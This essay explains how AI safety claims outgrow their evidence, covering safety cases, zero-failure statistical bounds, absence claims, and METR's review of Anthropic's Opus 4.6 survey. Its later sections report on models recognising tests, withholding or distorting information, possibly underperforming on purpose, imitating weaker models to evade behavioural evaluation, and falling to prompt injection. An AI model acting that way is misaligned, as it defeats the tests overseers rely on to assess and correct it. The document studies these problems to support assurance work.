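# How AI safety claims outgrow their evidence, and how to keep them within it

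## What a safety claim says and how it can outgrow its evidence

Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will not do unacceptable harm. Engineers have done this for decades with reactors and railways, and AI developers now do a version of it for language models. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. Strictly, then, people assure a claim about a system rather than the system itself, and a slightly different claim may need quite different grounds.

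A claim about an AI system usually starts close to its evidence, which might be a set of tests on one version under one set of conditions. As people repeat the claim, an engineer shortens it for a summary, a colleague applies it to the next model, and someone writing a sales page leaves out the conditions, until it is stronger or broader than the tests could show. Often nobody has lied, and the test results are still as good as they were. Finding where the claim went beyond its evidence requires a fairly exact idea of what a claim contains.

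### The safety case

The most developed form of assurance is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own in the late 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly checked whether companies followed set rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows its own plant best, has to argue that it meets the goal. The UK defence standard's definition, quoted in the paper, ties a safety case to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Under this definition, a safety case for an autopilot in one aircraft does not cover its use in another.

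*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divides a safety case into four components. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: what the system is, who can access it and how, which later changes the case still covers, how long it stays valid, and what it assumes. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break an objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence supports each claim. The evidence is the collected material, such as evaluation results or reports from red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its failures.

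Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined trillion-parameter model, open to anyone with a free online account, while a second AI flags suspected misuse to staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability limits. The evidence includes an evaluation report and a forecast of how much later improvements might raise the model's capabilities. The scope allows a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the developer has used up that margin, it must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for this kind of case as sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

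Two of their rules matter for what follows. First, the system counts as unsafe until the argument for its safety is convincing, so gaps in the argument count against the developer. Second, the objective has to concern an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" doesn't meet this rule, because it describes a procedure and leaves out the results.

A related notation, claims–arguments–evidence, uses "claim" for every statement in the structure, including the objective at the top. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in this notation as a rule that connects a claim to what one knows or assumes. The argument is the easiest part for readers to skip, because a claim with a test result beside it looks complete.

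A safety case can have every part in place and still claim too much. The standard's companion volume, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers assurance cases, which include safety cases. It prescribes their structure and terminology but expressly sets no requirements on the quality of their contents. It does warn that uncertainty can enter through the inference, the context or the evidence, and that a convincing argument should assert its claims "only to the specified levels of validity and confidence". Authors may not keep to those levels. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them more on face validity than on conclusive evidence that they work.

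Developers also make safety claims in system cards and risk reports. A system card is a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably contain inability arguments already, so it is worth looking for scope and argument there even if no heading marks them. A risk report gives the developer's own assessment of the risks its models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing such reports with as few redactions as possible, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards.

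### The parts of a claim

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines a claim more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, with limited uncertainty, for a certain time and under stated conditions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes the 2019 wording of this definition. The definition can be rearranged into a form with six fields: the system and its version, the property, its acceptable limit, the conditions of use, the period, and the speaker's confidence in the claim.

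To fill in the form, suppose a developer takes 300 harmful requests in English from a public list and sends each one once, as a single message, to version 3 of its assistant with the ordinary settings. The test takes one week in March. A grader uses a written rule to mark each answer as harmful or not harmful, and finds none harmful.

The size is realistic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines test suites including StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520). The table compares the developer's record with what a reader may take from the sentence "the assistant is safe".

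| Field | The test record | "The assistant is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | version 3, ordinary settings | any version |
| Property | harmful answers, by the grader's rule | any kind of harm |
| Acceptable limit | none among 300 answers | none possible |
| Conditions of use | the listed requests, as single messages in English | any use by anybody |
| Period | one week in March | no end date |
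| Confidence | high for the 300 answers, limited for any others | unstated |

Even the left-hand entries are less simple than they look. Kaur points out that a model's harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for drawing out harmful answers, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers had in mind and the way they sampled. Changing the scoring rule may change the rate, even if the model stays the same. So "no harmful answers" is an incomplete entry in the property field unless it includes the scoring rule.

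### From the test result to "the assistant is safe"

The record supports this sentence: "In the test week, version 3 gave no harmful answer to the 300 requests." Five small edits turn it into the wording in the right-hand column of the table.

An engineer puts the sentence into the present tense: "Version 3 gives no harmful answer to the 300 requests." This extends the claim from one week in March to the indefinite present. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a different answer on a second try, and each request in this test was sent only once.

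Someone drafting a summary finds the number too fussy and writes, "Version 3 gives no harmful answer to harmful requests." The claim now also covers long conversations, other languages, and requests that a determined person has disguised as fiction or code. Even for further requests drawn in the same way as the 300, the model could still give a harmful answer about once in a hundred requests. For requests drawn in another way, Kaur notes, the result sets no upper limit on that rate without an added assumption linking the two kinds of request.

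"The assistant gives no harmful answer to harmful requests" drops the version. This edit is easy to make without noticing, because customers know the product by its name, which stays the same when version 4 arrives. A claim can also outgrow its evidence without any change in wording. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner may then keep repeating the old claim after the model has changed.

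Then "gives no harmful answers" becomes "cannot give harmful answers", and the limit moves from none observed to none possible. (This could also count as a change in conditions, since "cannot" covers every effort anyone might make, and the fields overlap somewhat.) Kaur distinguishes between whether a model produces harmful answers at a certain rate and whether it can produce one under any procedure. A test that finds no harmful answers can provide evidence about the rate, but it provides little evidence that the model is incapable of producing one, however many prompts it contains. A single reproduced harmful answer is strong evidence that the model is capable of it.

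The last edit gives "The assistant is safe", which claims a new property. Besides producing harmful answers to harmful requests, an assistant could give a patient the wrong dose in reply to an innocent question or leak a customer's data, and the 300 requests did not test for either. The claim has also changed from descriptive to normative. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive results, such as a benchmark score, from normative claims that a model is safe enough or adequately mitigated. "Safe" contains a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which nobody in the example has made or defended.

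The edits changed every field except confidence, which none of the sentences stated. A flat assertion invites readers to assume certainty. Real documents can also lose their qualifiers, even from one page to another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the case's abstract reads "almost certainly incapable" while its main diagram reads "could not".

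### Guarantee inflation and scope creep

Guarantee inflation occurs when a claim becomes stronger or more certain while its evidence stays the same. In the example, changing the wording to "cannot" and to "safe" inflated the guarantee, and so did leaving out the level of confidence. Scope creep occurs when a claim is extended to systems, uses, conditions or periods that its evidence did not cover, as when the summary omitted the list of requests and the version number. The two often occur together, and one edit can cause both, but they need different fixes. Someone who wants to keep the wider scope has to test version 4, or test in Spanish, but more tests of that sort can't justify changing "did not" to "cannot".

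Changing a safety claim is a problem only when the new claim needs more evidence. A developer can always make a weaker claim, such as "Fewer than five of the 300 answers were harmful", which follows from the record and needs no new test. But a claim about a narrower subject can need more evidence. Suppose that good evidence puts the harm rate below 1% over a mixture of requests, one in ten of which concerns weapons. The rate for weapons requests alone could still be close to 10% if none of the other requests led to harmful answers. The evidence therefore doesn't support a claim of "below 1% on weapons requests".

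The distinction between valid and sound arguments helps explain why reviewers miss these changes. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The premises here, that there were 300 requests and that the grader found no harmful answer, stay true through all five edits, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A reviewer who checks the log against the raw answers will find no errors, because that check tests only the premises.

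### Drift, fraud and plain error

Drift is different from fraud and from an honest mistake. If the developer had found four harmful answers in March and deleted them from the log, that would be fraud, and rewording the claim would not help because the evidence itself would be corrupted. It would be an honest mistake if the grading script had skipped every answer longer than a page and missed harmful ones, since "no harmful answer" would then have been false from the day the developer first wrote it.

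A true claim with poor support is harder to tell apart from an inflated one, because an inflated claim can also be true without adequate support. If the developer had announced from the start that version 3 answers fewer than one harmful request in 100,000 harmfully, the claim might be true, but a test of 300 requests could not have shown it. Drift, by contrast, begins with a claim that the evidence did support, so someone can go back to the earlier wording (a fuller correction would fill in all six fields). Since an inflated claim can still be true, finding drift does not show that the system is dangerous.

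These categories can overlap. A manager who knows that the test covered only version 3, but tells a buyer that it covered version 4, is deceiving the buyer as well as letting the claim drift. Outsiders can seldom tell whether drift was deliberate. They can establish that a claim drifted by comparing two wordings and checking whether any evidence arrived in between, but they can't establish motive this way. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly set intention aside. Whether they count a statement as a frontier safety claim depends partly on how others are likely to use it, whatever the intent behind it.

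Sometimes a developer makes a stronger claim about old tests than it made at the time. In December, with version 3 under criticism, it might state that "our tests in March showed that the assistant was safe", although the tests did not show this and nobody said in March that they had. "Retroactive guarantee inflation" describes this fairly, but it is not an established technical term. The 2025 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary lists nineteen terms related to assurance, and none of them names a claim that has moved away from its evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues use "right-scaling" for the opposite change, cutting a claim down to what its evidence can support, and they would require it of authors who cannot show reviewers their evidence even in confidence.

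## What a test without failures can support

Version 3 of the imagined assistant gave no harmful answer to 300 harmful requests. A model that never gives harmful answers would produce the same result. A model that fails on one request in a thousand would also produce it about three times in four, but a model that fails on one in ten would almost never do so. The test is therefore evidence against high failure rates but can't rule out low ones, and some short algebra gives the approximate boundary between them.

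### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failing, and that no trial affects another. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. At some value of p, a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That value is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is roughly 3/n for any test of more than a few dozen trials. For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%.

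The 95% is a property of the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. This doesn't by itself mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

Whether a 1% failure rate is small depends on how many people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At a million similar requests a day, a 0.99% failure rate would mean just over 9,900 harmful answers. The true number may be zero, but a developer with only this test to go on can't rule out that many.

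Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials without a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the first three counts below. The last follows from the same formula.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they can support, at 95% confidence | Expected failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | below 0.10 | 100,000 |
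| 299 | below 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | below 0.001 | 1,000 |
| about 3 million | below 0.000001 | 1 |

The bottom row is plausible. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-trained model may produce an unsafe output for a given prompt. At that rate, a tester who samples ten answers to the prompt has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing an unsafe output.

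Srivastava says the developer should set the tolerable failure rate before the test. Otherwise a team with 29 clean trials could choose a limit of 10% afterwards to fit its result. Under his rules, the 300 trials support a limit of 1% if the developer chose it in advance. If the limit was 0.1%, the claim is "unresolved", which he distinguishes from safe. He says that nobody has yet validated his procedure empirically, though the bound is standard statistics and doesn't depend on the rest of the procedure.

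Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. The same is true of requests. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible before testing, then after 300 requests without a failure, the chance that the next 300 will also have none is 301/601, or just over half.

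Aircraft makers need failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. The makers also examine the design and construction, so when testing begins they already have strong reasons to expect few or no faults. If they start out 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand systems built by machine learning well enough for this. A language model's developer therefore can't simply assume that a test without failures supports a prediction that long.

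### When the assumptions fail

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the mix of requests matches real use, and the grader recognises every failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which 4,602 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence, and states the last two conditions alongside it. It adds that in practice an assessor would not be certain that the conditions held.

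Independence is the first assumption to fail when a prompt list contains many versions of the same request. Suppose the 300 requests are really 30 requests, each in ten paraphrases, and the model treats all ten alike. The test log would still show 300 requests without a failure, but the developer would have only 30 trials' worth of evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 9.5%.

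The mix of requests is harder to get right. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" is no substitute for sampling accurately from its actual use. If one live request in fifty comes at the end of a long conversation, and the test contained only single messages, the test places no limit on the failure rate for those long-conversation requests. If they all fail, the overall failure rate could be almost 3%, even if the 1% bound holds for the rest.

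A grader that misses failures at random weakens the bound only modestly. If it catches 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. A grader that always misses a whole kind of failure is much worse, because the clean record then provides no evidence about that kind. The bound also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. The paper on repeated inference reports its results under three scoring rules: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus anything else that isn't a refusal, and both of these plus gibberish.

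The formula is least reliable against attackers, because they choose their requests. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the model's training, a random sample of 300 will probably miss it. An attacker keeps trying until something works, then reuses it and perhaps posts it online. After that, the failure rate among the attacker's requests may be close to 100%. Srivastava argues that how likely someone is to attempt misuse also depends on the system and its controls, so results hold only for the level of effort and the version that the developer tested.

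The rate of failure under attack is therefore a separate quantity, and it seems to vary enormously between models. The startup Gray Swan tested models against 15 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives compromise rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This account is second-hand, so I would not rely on the figures to the decimal place.

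### Doubt about the test itself

None of these doubts shows up in the figure of 1%. Bishop and colleagues offer a way to count them. Suppose an expert will say only this much: with confidence 1 − x, the failure rate is below y. The remaining belief, x, could sit anywhere above y. The most pessimistic reading puts all of the confident part exactly at y and all of the doubt at a failure rate of 100%. The expected failure rate is then

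y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, x is 0.05 and y is 0.01, so the result is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595. An expert who gives no further detail may therefore have to plan for a failure rate of almost 6%, or 59,500 failures in a million requests. Most of that comes from the expert's doubt, which would still leave a rate of 5% if y were zero.

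Whether it is fair to treat the leftover 5% as total failure depends on the source of the doubt. If the developer is sure that the requests were representative and the grader reliable, and is unsure only because 300 is a small number, total failure is ruled out, because a model that always failed would have passed no trials. If we again treat all failure rates as equally plausible before the test, the expected rate after 300 clean trials is 1/302, or about a third of a percent. But if the 5% is the chance that the grader couldn't detect failures or the requests were the wrong ones, the clean run doesn't rule out even very high failure rates. Running more trials of the same kind would lower y without changing x.

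Bishop and colleagues themselves find the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. To get an expected failure rate of one in a thousand, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true rate was below one in ten thousand. Failure-free trials run after the expert has stated a belief lower the bound quickly. With 99% confidence in a rate below 0.0005, the worst-case expected rate starts at about 0.0105 and drops to 0.00057 after 50 such trials. However many more follow, it never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. The calculation again assumes a perfect grader and representative trials, so it can't settle doubts about either.

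The paper grew partly out of a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that the requirement could be relaxed to one in 1,000, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and representative testing later supported it with high confidence.

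### Claims that something is absent

A developer may want to claim that a model has no hidden goal, or that it lacks the ability to help build a weapon. How well a test supports an absence claim like these depends on how likely the test was to expose the goal or ability if the model had it. A failure rate is a poor way to think about such claims, because the model either has the property or lacks it.

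If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden dangerous property, the prior probability that a given model has it is 10%. A test that detects the property in 60% of the models that have it, with no false positives, would flag 60 models and pass 940, 40 of which have the property. A pass therefore lowers the probability from 10% to 40/940, or about 4%. If the test had no chance of detecting the property, all 1,000 models would pass and the probability would still be 10%.

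In general, with prior probability q and chance of detection d, Bayes' rule leaves q(1 − d)/(1 − qd) after a clean result. For a prior of 10%:

| Chance of detection | Probability of the property after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

People can dispute the prior, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Someone who started at 50% would still be at 29% after the test with a 60% chance of detection. Both people can agree on how far the result should move them if they agree on d, but a report that gives only the number of clean trials omits d.

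Repeating the test helps if each run has an independent chance of detecting the property. Two such runs, each with a 60% chance, would both miss it only 16% of the time, so if neither found it, the probability that it is present would fall to 1.7%. If the test missed the property for a reason that applies to every run, repeating it adds no evidence.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find that laws and policy frameworks increasingly rely on absence claims. They take seriously the possibility that d, the chance of detection, is zero. They argue that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. If a model can draw every distinction that its evaluator draws, it can imitate a less capable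 model exactly, and no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can tell the two apart. Harder test questions change the model's behaviour but do not remove this limit. The theorem shows that d can be zero under its conditions, but not that any existing model meets them. For most models, d presumably lies somewhere between the extremes.

A model doesn't have to hide anything for d to be low. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time. A model may fail a task on a bare prompt but succeed with a search engine and fifty attempts, so a team that stops at the bare prompt gets a clean result from a capable model. This has happened in published tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, or may need conditions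 that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI now gives "auditor" agents considerable computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. Such a search can raise d, but it can't supply a failure rate, because the auditors look for failures instead of sampling ordinary requests.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models also notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that new training cut the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might be confounding the result. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) states that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

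Both calculations become unreliable if the model can recognize tests. The zero-failure bound assumes that the model responds to test requests as it would to real ones. The Bayesian calculation depends on the probability that testing would detect a problem, and a deceptive model could bring that probability close to zero by behaving well whenever a request looks like a test.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in which the company says it thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also thinks a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice. Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic and to keep using safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring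 models after deployment.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate the effect's size or direction, so readers know the audit results need adjusting but not by how much.

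Surprisingly, models can do worse in a safety test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

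The results depended on what a model thought the test was for. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told the agent that it was in a test, which made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

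So recognising a test does not always make a model look better, and for these six the test made misbehaviour look more common than it was. Test cases were matched to real ones only approximately, as Infobae notes, and six models from one company are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help to rank models even where its failure rates differed from those in real use.

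None of this gives developers a stable way to correct for models recognizing tests. OpenAI expects that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's recognition of tests made the findings too hard to interpret, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

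Evidence from inside the model may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did better than a team without access to its data. Such exercises are probably the best way to estimate d, though an objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. Outside testers seldom get the access these methods require, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think the methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

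### Narrower claims

Many claims developers want to make are less ambitious than "the model has no hidden goal", and behavioural tests are enough to support many of them. Seth and Sankarapu object only to using behavioural evidence for absence claims with severe consequences. They accept that it is often adequate for claims about demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability. Behavioural evidence is also sufficient to show that a capability is present.

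These claims are easier to support because they concern the model's outputs. A lender who wants to know whether an assistant treats men and women differently can send it matched pairs of applications and check whether the answers differ by a given amount. The lender may also accept an uncertainty of 1%, which nobody would accept for help with a biological weapon. A narrow claim still needs representative requests and some check against real use, as the study of warnings shows.

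Sometimes a developer can make a claim that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. One of Srivastava's examples is a server that rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the model writes. A tester can check this by sending oversized refunds straight to the server, so it doesn't matter whether the model suspects a test.

A claim that something is absent can also be split into narrower claims that people can investigate. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim needs different evidence, from training data to logs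 of internal use, and only the second rests mainly on tests of behaviour. Apollo could find support for all four and still be unable to conclude that no model has a hidden goal, but readers would know which parts of that conclusion Apollo had checked.

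## From a narrow measurement to a general conclusion

A broad claim about a model usually rests on several narrow results and an argument that joins them. Each result can be accurate even if the claim goes further than the results together support. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its main evidence was a survey of sixteen employees. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, later reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how Anthropic got from the survey to its conclusion.

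Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) warns that AI may become able to do most of the research in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. Very fast progress could then upset the balance of power between countries, and models with dangerous goals could turn the new technology against people.

### The staff survey

Anthropic asked its staff because its automated tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most of the AI research tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's "rule-out" threshold of 0.6. A score below that threshold is evidence that the model can't match an entry-level researcher, but a higher score doesn't show that it can. In the model's system card, quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), Anthropic conceded that most of its automated evaluations no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the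 capability.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the sixteen respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and later wrote that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Four ended up with estimates below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

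Fifteen participants put the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold below 50%, and one did not answer. In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR called that inaccurate because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

The 50% threshold matters more than the miscount. Someone who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as someone who saw a chance of one in a thousand. If all fifteen had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have written the same sentence about them. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage. The Risk Report does mention the 50% when it describes the question, so a careful reader could find it. But SmarterX, an AI education company, left out the threshold and wrote that none of the sixteen believed the model could be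 a drop-in replacement within three months.

Anthropic's published description also left out the word "modest". Staff had doubted that modest improvements would be enough, but the description makes it sound as if they doubted that any improvements would be. METR considers this a slight overstatement.

METR also had doubts about the answers themselves. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help to rule ASL-4, one of Anthropic's higher safety levels, in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, so if anyone misread a question and gave an answer that implied less risk, the mistake would have stayed in the results. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think anyone came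 under strong pressure.

It is also unclear how well staff can judge such a question. METR's controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity left it sceptical that people give calibrated answers about how AI affects their own work. The sixteen Anthropic staff gave estimates of how much the model raised their productivity that ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs may explain some of that range, but they don't seem to have measured productivity in the same way. Some of their experience was also with versions of the model that hadn't finished training.

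### From an entry-level job to a catastrophe

The survey covered one kind of job at one company. The table lists the statements between the survey answers and the final claim, and what each needs beyond the one before it.

| Statement | What it needs beyond the line above |
|---|---|
| Fifteen of 16 staff put the chance of replacing an entry-level researcher below 50% | |
| Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher | staff judge this well, and their real estimates were far below 50% |
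| It cannot fully automate AI research | very little |
| It cannot fully automate research in any key field | AI research would be among the first dangerous fields to go |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | there is little danger short of full automation |

Going from one job to all of AI research is the easy part of the argument, because a system that can't do a junior researcher's work can't do all the work of a department that includes junior researchers.

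Extending the claim to other fields is harder. Anthropic called AI research the field it understands best and used it as an "early proxy" for the rest, which works only if AI research becomes automatable before, or at about the same time as, the other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is probably true but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Suppose that models learned to find and exploit software flaws without human help before they could run an AI laboratory. A survey of AI researchers would give no warning. METR suggests comparing models with human experts in each field, or running trials of how much a model speeds experts up. It did not look into the question deeply itself, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons. (Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons in other sections of the Risk Report, which METR did not review and which may fill part of this gap.)

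METR also objected to the last line of the table. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up massively without full automation. Anthropic seems to accept this elsewhere in the same document, where its industry-wide recommendations describe the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic then judged that its models did not meet that description, although it had discussed only full automation. METR agreed with four of the five claims it rated and marked itself "Uncertain" on whether a lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

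The wording also gets stronger from one page to another. In the body of the section, Opus 4.6 is "not at (or very close to)" full automation of research in key fields, while in the summary it is "far from" it. Anthropic first calls the risk "low for the time being" and, two pages later, "very low". It presents its test results and the staff survey in between, but bases both statements on the same limits to the model's capabilities. The phrase "far from" also appears in the body, about automating all of Anthropic's own AI research, but there Anthropic adds that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete evaluations.

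### A true conclusion on weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk, but METR did not think it was enough without the outside evidence.

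The strength of the lack of reports as evidence depends on how likely somebody was to notice and speak up. That is likely if a model takes over an entire science, but much less likely if a model doubles the pace of research inside one company. This part of METR's evidence therefore supports the claim about full automation better than it supports the claim about risk.

Even a reviewer who thinks a claim is true can have reason to call it inflated, because a reader of the Risk Report needs to know how much confidence the survey justifies. A good way to find out is to ask what the survey would have shown if the claim had been false. Suppose that Opus 4.6 really had been a few months of tinkering away from replacing junior researchers, and that the staff had sensed this and put the chance at 40%. Anthropic would have collected the same answers and could have drawn the same conclusion. The survey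 did help to rule out the possibility that most of the staff thought replacement likely, which is useful but falls far short of supporting "very low".

Most of the months of public use that reassured METR came after Anthropic published the report in February. By late April, that use was a good reason to believe the claim, but it did not make the survey better evidence, and it would not help in assessing the next model. METR's review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that took METR's agreement with the claim as support for the survey might use the same survey on a stronger model, for which the outside evidence did not yet exist and the claim might not hold.

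Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review. Anthropic requested no redactions and let METR publish the criticism. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details without giving them a general veto.

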